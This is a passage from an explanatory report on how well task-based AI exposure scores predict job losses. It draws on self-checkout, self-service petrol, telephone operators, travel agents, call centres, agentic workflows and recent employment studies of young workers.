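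The comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the shortage. A store that couldn't find enough cashiers had a good reason to install machines, and the survey recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram ads, which may appeal more to workers with complaints. If the machines did cause the shortage, premise 2 failed in an unusual way, because employers cut the hours they expected to save while the work still needed doing.

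### Theft, mistakes and the cost of the machines

In 2026 the University of Leicester published a study of losses at 39 retailers with combined annual sales of €1 trillion. Self-checkouts handled 54% of transactions in stores that had them, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026). Losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after a store introduced self-checkouts.

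Customers failed to scan something in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, which cost the retailer about €2.50 each time. Walkaways, in which a customer leaves without paying for anything, were much rarer but cost €88 each. Retailers can't easily tell theft from mistakes, and their estimates of the share due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, the industry group that commissioned the study, told The Grocer that ordinary people's everyday mistakes cause most of the loss.

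A rough calculation shows why these losses matter for jobs. Suppose a store has 1,000 purchases of $40 each. A cashier takes two minutes per purchase. At a self-checkout, the customer takes three minutes, and one attendant watches six machines in constant use. The cashier and the attendant each earn $15.81 an hour, the median for US cashiers. The table assumes that walkaways equal 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. ECR Retail Loss' *Managing walkaways at the self checkout* gives that range as typical among the few retailers that measure walkaways as a share of self-checkout sales.

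| Cost per 1,000 purchases | Staffed till | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $527 | $132 |
| Missed scans | not counted | $29 to $139 |
| Walkaways | not counted | $120 to $280 |
| Total | $527 | $281 to $551 |

The machines cut wage costs by 75%, but if losses are at the high end of the estimates, the store would do slightly better with cashiers. The example overstates the savings from self-checkout by leaving out the price of the machines, and understates them by ignoring losses at staffed tills and counting missing goods at their selling price.

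*AI in Context* reported in 2019 that Target was adding self-checkout machines while the pharmacy chain CVS was removing some. By 2024, according to Eom and Schneider, Target, Safeway, Dollar General and Walmart had all cut back, mainly citing customer satisfaction. Other retailers have tried to reduce the losses instead. On-screen prompts led customers to correct their own mistakes in more than 80% of cases in the Leicester study, and one retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after installing exit gates. Software and gates can take over part of the watching, so the attendant's new tasks may also be temporary.

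Laws could also determine how many attendants remain. In 2024 legislators debated the Retail Theft Prevention and Safe Staffing Act, a bill that would have regulated staffing levels where stores use self-checkout, according to The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024). In the example above, a limit of three machines per attendant would double the total spent on attendants' wages to $264 per 1,000 purchases, though closer supervision might also reduce losses. Postrel, in *The self checkout revolution*, argues against such a law because it would keep stores from changing how they use their workers. She has seen one person manage eight machines smoothly, and thinks employees would be more useful collecting online orders from the shelves. The disagreement is partly about whether stores move the spare hours to other work, as Postrel expects, or cut them, as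 the Los Angeles cashiers reported.

### Self-checkout or online shopping

*AI in Context* reported in 2019 that the number of US cashiers had risen since self-checkout arrived, and compared this with the growth in bank tellers after cash machines. Cashier numbers have since fallen, as teller numbers did. There were 449,200 fewer cashiers in 2025 than in 2016, a drop of 13%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected a loss of only 29,500 from 2016 to 2026.

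Its later projections were gloomier, though recent ones are less so. It projected a fall of 11% for 2023 to 2033, a figure that MyFuture's *Cashiers* reproduces, and a fall of 9.9% for 2024 to 2034, according to Wagedex. The latest projection is a fall of 200,600 jobs, or 6%, between 2025 and 2035. That is about 0.7% a year, less than half the average rate since 2016. The bureau also expects about 521,300 openings a year, all to replace cashiers who leave.

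The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in cashier employment to self-service checkouts and growing online sales, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Self-checkout still requires staff to check ages and sort out errors, but an online order removes the checkout visit and the attendant's work with it, much as mobile banking removed the visit to the branch.

Online shopping also gives some work back to employees. Shoppers have fetched their own groceries from the shelves since Piggly Wiggly opened a self-service store in 1916, but when they order online, an employee does it for them. Basker and colleagues therefore describe delivery services as the opposite of self-service. Some cashiers now collect orders for pickup, though stores may also give this work to people with other job titles.

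Comparing kinds of shop helps to separate the effects of self-checkout and online shopping. Only 5% of clothing-store workers in Eom and Schneider's survey reported self-checkout, so it can't explain much of any fall in cashier jobs there. The share was 58% in grocery stores and 41% in department and general merchandise stores. Petrol stations, which employ 19% of cashiers, lose few fuel sales to websites.

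Self-checkout could have removed roughly 10% of all cashier work. In the worked example, the machines cut staff time per purchase by 75%, so if they handle 54% of a store's purchases, checkout work in that store falls by about 40%. Grocery stores employ 30% of cashiers and general merchandise stores 16%. Multiplying the 40% by these shares and by the shares of workers who report self-checkout gives the 10% estimate.

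That is slightly less than the 13% fall since 2016, but it probably overstates how much of the fall self-checkout caused. Stores had installed many of the machines before 2016, people with full trolleys may prefer a staffed till, and cashiers do more than check out customers. Self-checkout was probably a major cause of the decline, and online shopping or other factors must account for a good part of the rest.

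### Self-service petrol

Self-service spread at petrol stations before it spread at grocery checkouts, and the petrol station data are better. The share of US petrol stations offering some self-service rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1992. Basker and colleagues had census records for 1977 to 1992 of each station's employees, pumps, and full-service and self-service gallons sold. They compared the same stations over time to estimate how many employees a station needed to sell each type of gallon, controlling for repair shops and convenience stores.

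In the preferred estimate, self-service cut the labour needed to sell petrol by about a quarter, so a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed three attendants instead of four. Other versions of the estimate range from 17% to about half. Most of these years came before drivers could pay at the pump, so someone still had to take the money. The saving was therefore much smaller than a simple reading of the attendant's job would have predicted, given that customers had taken over its most visible task.

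Drivers who pumped their own petrol paid less for it. In 1982, petrol cost about 7% more at a full-service pump. Converting a typical pump to self-service saved the station about $1,680 a year in wages but lost it between $5,740 and $10,740 because of the lower price. Basker and colleagues take this gap as a sign that stations were overcharging drivers who particularly wanted service. Supermarkets seldom charge less at a self-checkout, so their customers gain only if queues get shorter or the store lowers prices for everyone. Lajante, a researcher quoted by Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), doubts that stores will pass the value on to customers.

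Employment at places selling petrol rose by 13% between 1977 and 1992, from 721,300 to 817,263, although the number of them fell by 15%. Stations closed their repair shops, opened convenience stores and stayed open longer. The share of petrol station workers who called themselves attendants fell from about 46% in 1979 to 27% in 1992. In New Jersey and Oregon, which banned self-service, the share rose from 43% to 60%, though that sample is small.

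The industry therefore grew while the attendant's occupation shrank, and many of the new jobs were for cashiers. Petrol stations now employ about 590,000 of them. A forecast based on the attendant's tasks could have predicted the occupation's decline, but it would have missed the jobs created by the stations' shops. Supermarkets have not yet found a comparable source of new jobs to offset self-checkout, though collecting online orders may become one.

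### Time saved and hours paid for

Customers' unpaid work also distorts measures of productivity. Gallons sold per employee rise when drivers fill their own tanks, even if employees and drivers together spend the same amount of time on each sale. Basker and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured productivity growth by 12.5% between 1977 and 1992 at stations with no shop or repair business.

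An exposure score could rank the barcode scanner above self-checkout, even though only self-checkout moved tasks from the cashier to the customer. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a technology would at least halve the time it takes. A scanner might pass that test for entering prices, but it changed only that one task in the cashier's job and saved the average store about 4% of its labour. Self-checkout would fail the test, because customers take at least as long to scan their shopping as trained cashiers do. Yet it split the cashier's job, moving scanning, bagging and payment to the customer and leaving an attendant to supervise.

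## When scores understate job loss

Exposure scores can fail to predict job losses larger than those from self-checkout, partly because averaging across tasks gives no special weight to the one task that keeps a person in the job.

### Jobs with few tasks

Imas and his co-author think we should worry more about truck drivers than management consultants, although consultants are far more exposed to AI by the usual measures. A consultant analyses data, designs presentations, advises clients and coordinates a team, so plenty of work remains when software drafts the slides. A long-haul driver mainly drives the truck safely, while other people load it and plan the deliveries.

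They call the number of tasks in a job its dimensionality. If a job has only one task, automating that task eliminates the job, and the firm also has more reason to pay for it. In their example, automating a task costs $10 million, and the firm employs 100 people at $60,000 a year each. If the job has a single task, automation saves $6 million a year and pays for itself in 20 months. If the job has 20 equally long tasks, automating one saves at most $300,000 a year, and the firm needs at least 33 years to recover its money.

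Automating the last task in a job saves more wages than automating the others only if the firm can't pool the saved time across workers. If 100 workers each split their time evenly among 20 tasks and the firm can pool the time saved, automating any one task lets it cut five jobs. In trucking, pooling is almost impossible because somebody has to sit in the cab for the whole trip. Driving software therefore saves hardly any wages if it only steers on the highway under a driver's supervision, but nearly all of them if it needs nobody in the cab.

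The share of hours spent on the main task is a better guide to a job's dimensionality than the number of tasks on its O\*NET list, which depends on how finely the list divides the work. Few occupations are narrow by this measure, but some of the narrow ones are very large. Imas puts the number of American truck drivers at roughly 3 million, and he is also concerned about the millions of warehouse workers who pick, pack and sort goods.

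Scores designed for language models add a second error. The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues rates driving as unexposed because a language model can't steer a vehicle. A driver's score therefore comes from side tasks, such as logging working hours, and wouldn't change if self-driving improved.

Imas reports that by 2026, Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics were running large pilots and commercial deployments of autonomous trucks on constrained routes. This is good evidence that the technology has reached paying customers, but not yet that it has eliminated jobs. Imas gives no count of driverless trucks or of drivers who have lost work to them.

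The limit on routes also affects which drivers lose jobs. Suppose a trip takes ten hours, eight of them on a highway that a driverless truck can handle. Human driving falls by 80%, and local drivers at each end do the other two hours. Long-haul jobs on that route could nearly disappear while local jobs increase.

### Telephone operators

Machines took over telephone operators' main task almost everywhere. In 1920 operators made up about 2% of the US female workforce, and AT&T, which employed most of them, was soon the country's largest employer. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers did part of that work themselves by turning a dial, which sent electrical pulses to equipment that completed the circuit.

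Telephone companies made this change one city at a time, and in cities of up to 100,000 people they typically converted every subscriber at once. This let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare young women in cities that had converted with those in cities that had not, using census records from 1910 to 1940. They dated the conversions from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their sample had 2,846 cities, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Before the conversions, employment, marriage and school enrolment followed similar trends in both groups.

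After a city converted to dial telephone service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had provided only about 2% of employment for that age group, but up to 40% of operators left each year, so telephone companies were always hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the loss may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected generations.

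An unweighted score could have been far too low for telephone operators. After local calls were automated, operators still handled long-distance calls, information requests and emergencies. A list of those four tasks, counted equally, would give a score of 25%. AT&T's engineers came closer in the 1910s, when they projected up to 80% fewer operators in large cities, presumably because they knew how much of the work was local calls. However, the measured fall probably overstates the loss among operators of all ages, because the remaining tasks needed experienced women, who tended to be older.

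Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 women who already worked as operators to the next census, using family trees that genealogists had linked to census records to follow them through marriages and changes of surname. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not converted and with working neighbours of similar age and family circumstances. Ten years later, operators from converted cities were less likely to still be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Many of the women would have left work anyway, which made the average loss smaller.

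Women who reached working age after the conversion did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became secretaries and typists or took lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Someone who correctly predicted that operators would lose their jobs would have been wrong to conclude that young women's employment would fall.

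The change was also slow to arrive. Inventors had a working mechanical system in the early 1890s, but AT&T's engineers did not recommend it until 1917, and the last Bell telephones switched to dialling in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that almost everything else AT&T did depended on call switching, so the company had to reorganise around the machines first. A prediction in 1895 that local operators would disappear would have seemed wrong for more than twenty years, even though each exchange eventually changed over in a few minutes.

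### Travel agents

Customers can also bypass an occupation, as bank customers did with mobile banking. Travellers who book their own flights don't need an agent for searching and ticketing, and they usually go without the agent's advice as well.

Suppose a travel agency's agents spend half their time on bookings, which software can do, and half on advice, so their exposure score is 50%. If 70 of the agency's 100 clients start booking for themselves, the agency loses the advice work for those clients too. If software then makes the bookings for the other 30, the agency needs 85% less of its agents' time. The score could be correct for every task and still understate the loss, because it doesn't account for clients leaving.

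Average weekly pay at US travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average as most of the jobs disappeared. Garicano, writing in Silicon Continent, attributes the increase to the tasks that machines didn't take over. The remaining agents charge planning fees and belong to luxury consortia that offer their clients upgrades, and he says they earn more per hour than they used to.

A reader of Silicon Continent objected that the lowest-paid agents may simply have dropped out of the data. The objection is strong because this alone could produce the whole increase. If six of ten agents in 2000 earned 79% of the private-sector average and the other four earned 99%, their average was 87%. If the six then leave and nobody gets a raise relative to other workers, the average becomes 99%. The best-paid agents may even have lost ground. If the four had started at 105% and the six at 75%,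 the average would still have been 87%, but an average of 99% today would mean that the remaining four had fallen by six points.

Pay in 2000 was surely distributed less neatly than this, and some agents probably did gain from moving to expensive trips. To find out how many, researchers would need to follow the same agents over time, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with operators. Weekly earnings also can't show that hourly pay rose unless hours stayed the same.

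### Agents that run a whole workflow

Rating tasks one at a time assumes that a person will still coordinate them. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own tools. If it can also coordinate the tasks, it removes the hand-offs that made the bundle hard to split up.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, imagine an agent that closes a firm's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality. A task-by-task forecast would leave the bookkeepers with the remaining 20% of the work. Gupta and Kumar instead expect the firm to eliminate the role and have one reviewer catch the errors of fifty agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, one job remains for every fifty the firm had, a 98% loss.

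The reviewer in this example would have 48 minutes a week to check what used to be 40 hours of work. That might be enough if the software reliably flagged doubtful entries, but not if the reviewer had to find them.

Gupta and Kumar propose an Agentic Task Exposure (ATE) score to capture this risk. For each task they multiply four numbers between 0 and 1, and then add up the results:

ATE = sum over tasks of (importance × capability × coverage × adoption)

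Capability is how well current agents do the task, and adoption is how widely employers in a region will have deployed agents by a given year. Coverage, the new part, measures how far an agent can do the task without handing it to a person. It starts at 1 and falls if the task description contains certain words. For example, "negotiate" cuts it by 25% and "diagnose" by 30%.

This formula can't do what it was designed to do. According to the paper, earlier measures in effect set coverage at 1, so adding a factor that never exceeds 1 can only lower the score. The formula also still adds up the tasks separately, with no term for an agent's ability to do several in a row. Bookkeeping clerks in the San Francisco area score 0.41 for 2027, which is much like an ordinary exposure score and doesn't reflect the 98% loss in the example.

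The choice of keywords also affects the scores. Judges tie with credit analysts for the highest score in 2030, at 0.47, because their task descriptions contain almost none of the keywords that trigger a penalty. When Gupta and Kumar tried a broader list of phrases, judges received seven more penalties, including one for sentencing defendants. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their scores are upper bounds and that the constitution protects judges' jobs.

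The main results depend mostly on how fast employers adopt agents, which nobody knows. Depending on the assumed speed, between 2.5% and 87.3% of the 236 occupations in the San Francisco area pass the threshold for moderate risk by 2027. The scores had almost no correlation (−0.04) with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024. Gupta and Kumar reply that those years were too early to show an effect. They may be right, but the score has yet to pass a test at the level of occupations. Their concern about workflows is still a good one.

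### How long a task AI can complete

The evidence is better on how much continuous work an agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

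An agent that succeeds only 50% of the time can still threaten a job if its work is quick to check. Suppose a clerk takes 16 hours to close the month's books and three hours to check an agent's attempt. If half the attempts succeed and the clerk asks again after each failure, the expected human time is six hours (3 ÷ 0.5), which saves more than 60% of the clerk's time.

Most of METR's tasks are in software, though, and their answers are easy to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than real paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an automated test. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. Its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,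 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Checking a set of accounts falls somewhere in between, because software can confirm that the totals balance, but someone who knows the business has to notice that an expense is in the wrong category.

The pace of improvement in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,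 though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of a clerk's work. But a 2023 rating, based on an imagined model that could read only about 2,000 words, is an even worse guide to how many consecutive tasks an agent can now do.

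### Call centres

Feigenbaum and Gross note that the share of working women who were telephone operators was similar to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. Customer service is the closest current test of whole-job automation, because a chatbot that resolves a customer's problem handles the entire call.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. It had not done so in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT they have stalled or declined while other office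 work has kept growing.

By contrast, the Philippine industry reports that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

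Both counts can be right. Companies may be moving calls from rich countries to the Philippines while the total shrinks. The Philippine figure also includes back-office work that doesn't involve phone calls, and it stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the global decline.

The 5.3% global fall is still smaller than AI assistance alone could explain. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every call centre had that gain and customers had the same number of problems, employers would need 13% fewer people (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The fall therefore doesn't show that chatbots are replacing whole jobs. Most call centres may not have had the full gain yet, or customers may be asking for more help.

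Larger cuts may be coming. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, according to Revelio Labs. The Philippine industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though that would still require growth of about 4% a year. If hiring slows, AI may not be the only cause, because American legislators are considering a bill to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad.

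Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely reach the better-paid office jobs that are still growing. Only 10.8% of those who change occupation go into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

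## How exposure scores compare with employment data

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly compared exposure scores with employment records and reached conflicting conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from their choices of which score to use, which outcome to measure, which workers to compare and what period to cover.

The choice of outcome measure matters because unemployment rates can miss a slowdown in hiring. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. School leavers whom a firm would once have hired as clerks are therefore not counted as unemployed clerks.

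The starting date of a test matters because of the pandemic. In spring 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and by about 5 in the most exposed, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026). The less exposed occupations then recovered the jobs they had lost, so a test that starts in 2020 or 2021 can show exposed occupations falling behind even if AI had no effect.

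Steele and Cruz found that measures published from 2021 onward agree with each other more than older ones do, so the choice of score matters less than it used to.

A test can also be too weak to detect a real effect. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) compared an OECD index of AI hiring with employment in 24 European countries. Where the index was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower. But two or three countries supplied most of the evidence, and the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect was at least 1.8 times that size, so a null result would have been weak evidence that there was no effect.

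### The 2013 probabilities

Frey and Osborne's probabilities can be tested over the longest period. ITIF (2022), a US technology policy think tank, compared them with employment growth between 2013 and the end of 2021. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, which it lists as the highest-risk occupation, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the lowest-risk. Across all occupations, higher risk went with slower growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the probabilities explained about 7% of the variation in growth (0.26² = 0.07).

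Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* finds that occupations once labelled fully automatable were more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink over the next five years, but their average decline was only 2%. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022) examines occupations described as highly vulnerable in well-known works on robots and AI. It finds little evidence of dramatic employment trends in past data or official projections.

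The probabilities therefore ranked occupations slightly better than chance but were almost no use for predicting the size of the losses. The test isn't entirely fair, because Frey and Osborne were writing about "a decade or two" and 2021 was only eight years later. The pandemic may also explain some of the odd cases, including the therapists, many of whom work in hospitals and nursing homes.

### Young workers in payroll records

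*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known test of the newer scores. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and sorts occupations into five groups by the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. In the most exposed group, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers rose by 6% to 9%.

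Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm in the same month, because young workers in exposed occupations may have worked for firms that were doing badly. If a bank cuts every group of staff by 10%, this comparison excludes that cut and counts only any further loss among the exposed workers. Measured this way, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. For older workers, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

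They also used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations by how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand work over to AI and grew in those where AI mostly assists. Salaries followed similar trends in exposed and unexposed occupations.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the employment gap for young workers at 19%, using data through June 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 16% because it comes from a simpler comparison between the two most exposed groups and the other three. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in the data through July 2025.

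The 19% gap in young workers' employment combines a fall of about 11% in the more exposed occupations with growth of about 10% in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Without that growth, the same fall would have produced a gap of only about 11%.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive, not causal, and give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates the widespread use of generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data, the estimates that compare workers within firms pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation. This weakens the 16% estimate in particular, because the within-firm comparison was the best reason to think it reflected more than the fortunes of certain firms.

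### Declines before ChatGPT

The job market for AI-exposed occupations had already weakened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. That chance is usually much lower in exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups such as construction. The gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022, and the risk in exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

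People looking for a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The university classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for all graduates. It is harder for a weak market to explain why the pay premium for graduates with more exposed first jobs shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT.

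Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, make a similar case in *Looking for the Ladder* using 238 million job advertisements. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and junior and senior vacancies then fell roughly in parallel. Nearly half of the later fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. Few large firms could have reorganised their work around AI by then.

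A general hiring slowdown would shrink the youngest age group most. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by 25%. Every older group loses its oldest workers but gains as many from the group below.

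A one-time hiring freeze in 2022 can explain why the gap opened but not why it grew. If employers had frozen hiring that year and then resumed normal hiring, the youngest group would stay 25% short until 2026, when the missing recruits would turn 26, and then recover. But in the payroll data the gap widened from 15% to 19% over the last year, so employers must have kept hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

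Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the decline within firms becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier losses. The dispute is therefore mostly about what has happened since 2024. The unemployment claims that Frank and colleagues used are less informative about that period, because a firm that stops hiring beginners without laying anyone off adds no claims.

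### Interest rates, over-hiring and the business cycle

Both sides of the argument about interest rates cite the same 2020 study, led by Gregor Zens. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that higher rates especially harm workers whose tasks are easy to automate. They add that about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found in the study's data that AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

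The two readings don't strictly contradict each other, since work that was easy to automate in 2020 isn't the same as work exposed to language models. Frank and colleagues ran a more direct test. After they accounted for the effect of interest rates on exposed groups, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more about unemployment risk. But the steepest rise in rates in four decades began eight months before ChatGPT's release and continued after it, so the calculation can't separate the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT very reliably. The payroll gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

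Software firms had further reasons to cut back. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, and from the 2022 tax year a change to Section 174 of the US tax code made them spread the cost of developers' salaries over five years instead of deducting it at once. Frank and colleagues present the tax change only as a hypothesis. These causes could account for much of the fall in employment among young software developers, but they explain little of the change in customer service employment. The payroll gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

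The business cycle is a broader competing explanation for weak employment among young workers. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which young people suffer first because they depend on new vacancies. But another St. Louis Fed paper, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes 45% of the fall in young workers' employment rate and a third of the rise in their unemployment to AI-related changes in labour demand.

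### Tests that found little or no effect

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, ranked occupations by Felten's exposure score in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (2025). Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 among the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

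Repeating the analysis with four other scores gave broadly similar results. Under two of the five scores, both produced by language models, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. These differences are small, and the study mostly measures people who already had jobs. It also ends before the period in which later studies find the largest losses.

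Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out that a firm may give an exposed worker a colleague's tasks and let the colleague go, as with the merged negotiator and payroll clerk. A researcher comparing exposed and unexposed workers could then find that exposure protects employment, and none of the tests in this section would reliably detect the mistake.

Danish researchers Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used surveys of chatbot use instead of exposure scores. They linked the surveys to official records and found essentially no effect on workers' earnings or hours, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. Workplaces that adopted AI created and eliminated jobs at much the same rate as others. The number of young workers in exposed occupations did fall, but AI didn't explain the decline. In a second wave, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, yet the researchers still found no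 measurable effect on earnings, according to Frank and colleagues.

These strong results from Denmark cast doubt on any claim that adoption quickly leads to job losses, but they can't show whether workers' tasks were hard to separate or chatbots saved little time. Evidence from other countries differs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a Swedish study that found fewer young workers in exposed occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that junior employment at US firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Those firms hired fewer juniors rather than losing more of them. But firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and Frank and colleagues note that junior employment had begun to flatten in mid-2022.

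### Results to June 2026

Dominski and colleagues published the most thorough recent test in November 2026. They split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and asked three language models to rate each piece at four stages of AI: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Most studies give each occupation one fixed score, but this one measures how much each occupation's exposure rose, as the difference between its first and last scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared that rise with the change in employment in the Current Population Survey between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, among occupations with similar workforces.

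The table gives the estimated change in the number of workers for each extra 12 points of exposure, roughly the difference between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small.

| Workers | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.9 | −4.7 to +1.0 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
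| Aged 30 to 49 | +0.7 | −2.5 to +3.8 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | −0.8 | −4.5 to +2.9 |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 | −14.9 to −4.7 |
| Under 30, with a degree | −2.9 | −9.7 to +3.9 |
| Aged 30 to 49, with a degree | +4.5 | +0.3 to +8.7 |

On the simple reading of a score, in which all six premises hold, an occupation with 12 more points of exposure would lose about 12% more of its jobs. The estimate for all workers is about 2%, and the true figure could be zero. For young workers without a degree, the range includes 12%. That match is partly luck, since the scale combines three different ratings and three years may be too short for employers to adjust. Still, the simple reading came closest to the estimate for the least experienced and least educated group.

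The estimate for all workers shows no significant effect, but the survey is too small to rule out sizeable losses. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 31 points apart, so the range in the first row allows anything from roughly 12% less employment growth in the most exposed quarter to 2% more.

Dominski and colleagues ran the same calculation for the years before ChatGPT and found almost no difference among workers under 30 (−0.7). Office and administrative jobs accounted for 42% of the later decline, and customer service representatives for about a quarter, which fits the fall in call centre employment. Computer occupations contributed only 2%. About two fifths of the estimate came from occupations with a below-average rise in exposure, such as nursing, where young workers' employment held steady or grew, so part of the gap reflects growth in those occupations, as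 in the payroll data.

The decline was 3% to 5% in comparisons ending in 2025 and reached about 8% only in those ending in 2026. If AI is the cause, the larger decline could mean that agents have begun to contribute, but two quarters of data are too few to establish that.

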